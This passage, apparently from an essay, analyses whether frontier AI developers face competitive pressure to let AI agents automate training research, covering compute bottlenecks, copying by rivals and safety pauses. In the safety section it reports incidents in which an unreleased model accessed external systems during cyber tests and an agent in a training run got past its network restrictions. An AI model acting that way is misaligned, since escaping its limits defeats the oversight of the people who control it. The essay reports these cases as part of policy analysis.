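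The 9 percent is also an average over more than a year, and the gain per point is probably rising as models get better at research. Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, another of the economists, call the calibration "very loose" in a note for METR (2026) and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) derives a similar condition from a different model and adds that a system can cross the threshold before any acceleration is visible.

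However, a company whose agents make research 50 percent faster gains on its rivals even if the acceleration later fades, so competitive pressure to automate can exist without a self-sustaining loop.

### Improvements that run out

Agents probably improve some parts of training much more than others. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with two necessary steps whose compute adds up:

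$$\frac{1}{A}=\frac{1}{A_1}+\frac{1}{A_2}$$

A is the overall efficiency, and A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two steps. As with Amdahl's law, the step that agents cannot improve limits the overall gain. If the two steps start out equal, making one ten times as efficient makes the whole only 1.8 times as efficient. Kernel speedups are also limited, since a kernel that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed.

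Agents also seem to exhaust easy improvements quickly. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR experiment on speeding up nanoGPT training, in which human labour cost roughly $2,500 for each 1 percent of speed-up. An AI agent found its first improvements for less, but its progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars. The agent's result comes from a single run, so a different agent or more attempts might get further. If the pattern holds, a company that spends ten times as much on agents will not get ten times the improvement, and rivals can find the easy gains too.

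### Does compute for experiments limit the gain?

Suppose agents do the work of ten times as many researchers, but the company has no more chips. If every idea needs a fixed amount of compute for testing, research doesn't speed up at all. If labour and compute can partly replace each other, it speeds up somewhat. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of developing a model. In a standard economic model with labour N and experimental compute E, that share becomes an exponent:

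$$R = N^{1/3}\,E^{2/3}$$

If research effort scales with the cube root of labour, ten times the labour gives 10^(1/3), or about 2.2, times the research effort. Whitfill and Wu tried to use price changes to estimate how easily labour and compute replace each other, but their results were inconclusive.

Training compute may be a separate limit. Gundlach's results suggest that the most important innovations pay off mainly in large runs. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM in their tests was about 6-fold at 10¹⁵ operations and 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶, as Ho points out. An extreme version of this idea is

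$$C=\min(A,T)\times T$$

where T is training compute and C is capability. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms add nothing until the company trains with more compute. Agents that produced excellent algorithms on a fixed number of chips would soon stop making progress.

Cunningham and colleagues also give a reason to doubt this limit. Researchers may have found methods that favour large runs because compute was growing, and agents working with fixed compute could look for methods that suit small runs. Ho adds that capabilities improved over the past year with little growth in training compute, and he attributes the improvement mostly to better data. He still expects compute to be a strong constraint, but not strong enough to rule out a rapid acceleration.

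Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic about growth in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* In their simulation, full automation of software research and 5 percent automation elsewhere lead to explosive growth within six years, and bottlenecks do not prevent it if automation spreads fast enough. This does not contradict Cunningham's estimate, because the simulation starts from fully automated software research, which no company has achieved. The simulation also includes the extra research that higher economic output pays for. In a report listed on Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page, Phil Trammell, who worked on Cunningham's paper, argues that the need to divide work, coordinate it and combine the results would also limit even millions of automated researchers.

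If compute is the main limit, companies will compete mainly for chips. If one company's training method cuts compute use by 40 percent, a rival with twice the chips could match it without adopting the method, since the rival needs only 1.67 times the compute.

### Copying, review and debugging

A company's lead also shrinks as rivals copy its methods. Kimi K2 used a version of Muon less than a year after the post that introduced the optimizer. In cyber tests, the best open-weight model matched the scores that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. In the table, a 10 percent saving is worth at most about five weeks, which would be hard to notice within a gap of six to seven months.

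The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, estimates in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) that the compute needed to match an existing capability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year between 2023 and 2025. On this estimate, followers can catch up much faster than the estimates of a factor of 3 or 6 a year suggest, but catching up is easier than overtaking. Some of the fall may come from distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a stronger model's outputs, and this does not help a company that wants to train the strongest model.

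A company keeps its advantage longer if its method stays secret. Staff who change jobs can remember a short formula, but not the weights of a learned optimizer. But those weights are hard to debug, which makes developers reluctant to use them. If a learned optimizer saves 1 percent of the compute but adds a 2 percent chance of a failure that wastes half the run, the expected loss is also 1 percent and cancels the saving.

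Human review also slows automation, as Anthropic has found, and a company that automates the review has to trust the system that does it. A change to the training data or the loss function needs much more review than a new kernel, because its effects may appear only in the finished model.

### Safety conditions on training

eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement-learning run in August 2026 while it strengthened its safeguards. An unreleased model had accessed external systems during internal cyber tests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the run stayed on hold until 28 August, ten days after the announcement. Anthropic's post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says it also paused some of its higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks that summer. In September,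 the Press Trust of India reported a second pause at OpenAI, after an agent in a training run got past its network restrictions.

A ten-day delay is about three times as long as the lead from a 1 percent saving, and a delay of several weeks is comparable to the lead from a 10 percent saving. Both companies accepted such delays during a close race, so competition did not force them to take every advantage. The comparison probably overstates what they gave up, because other research continued during the pauses.

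Rules that bind every developer would weaken the pressure further, because a company that slowed down for safety would not lose ground to its rivals. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) called on OpenAI's behalf for mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do. That month, OpenAI also proposed safety cases before frontier training. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. It would be easier to write for a run with a fixed recipe than for one in which a model can change its own training. American rules would not bind developers in other countries, however, so some pressure would remain.

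### The pressure at each level of control

Doing nothing hurts a developer most at the level of offline search, because untuned settings can waste a large part of a run's compute. At company scale, even a small gain from search covers its cost. But engineers can do much of this work with small models and published scaling rules, and they can copy the results as formulas or settings. Developers are therefore under strong pressure to tune well but only modest pressure to replace engineers with a search program.

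Developers are currently under almost no pressure to adopt learned optimizers, because they saved nothing over Muon at the largest size in public tests. A reliable 10 percent saving at frontier scale would change that, especially if the company that found it kept the optimizer's weights secret.

Controllers that change settings during a run have shown no clear advantage for pretraining. The case for them is stronger in reinforcement learning, where population-based training has beaten fixed settings. The pressure to automate training could grow as developers use more of their compute for reinforcement learning. But simple rules may achieve much of the same gain, and rivals can easily copy them.

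The pressure to automate is strongest at the fourth level, where language models work on the training of their successors. If agents speed up research, a company that refuses to use them falls further behind every month, and copying last year's methods won't close the gap. It can buy coding agents from its competitors, but those competitors may keep their best models for themselves.

Letting agents write and test training code does not require letting them decide what goes into a frontier run. A three-day human review before such a run takes about as much time as a 1 percent efficiency gain saves. Requiring approval for the thousands of small experiments before the run is a much heavier burden, so companies have more reason to take people out of that stage.
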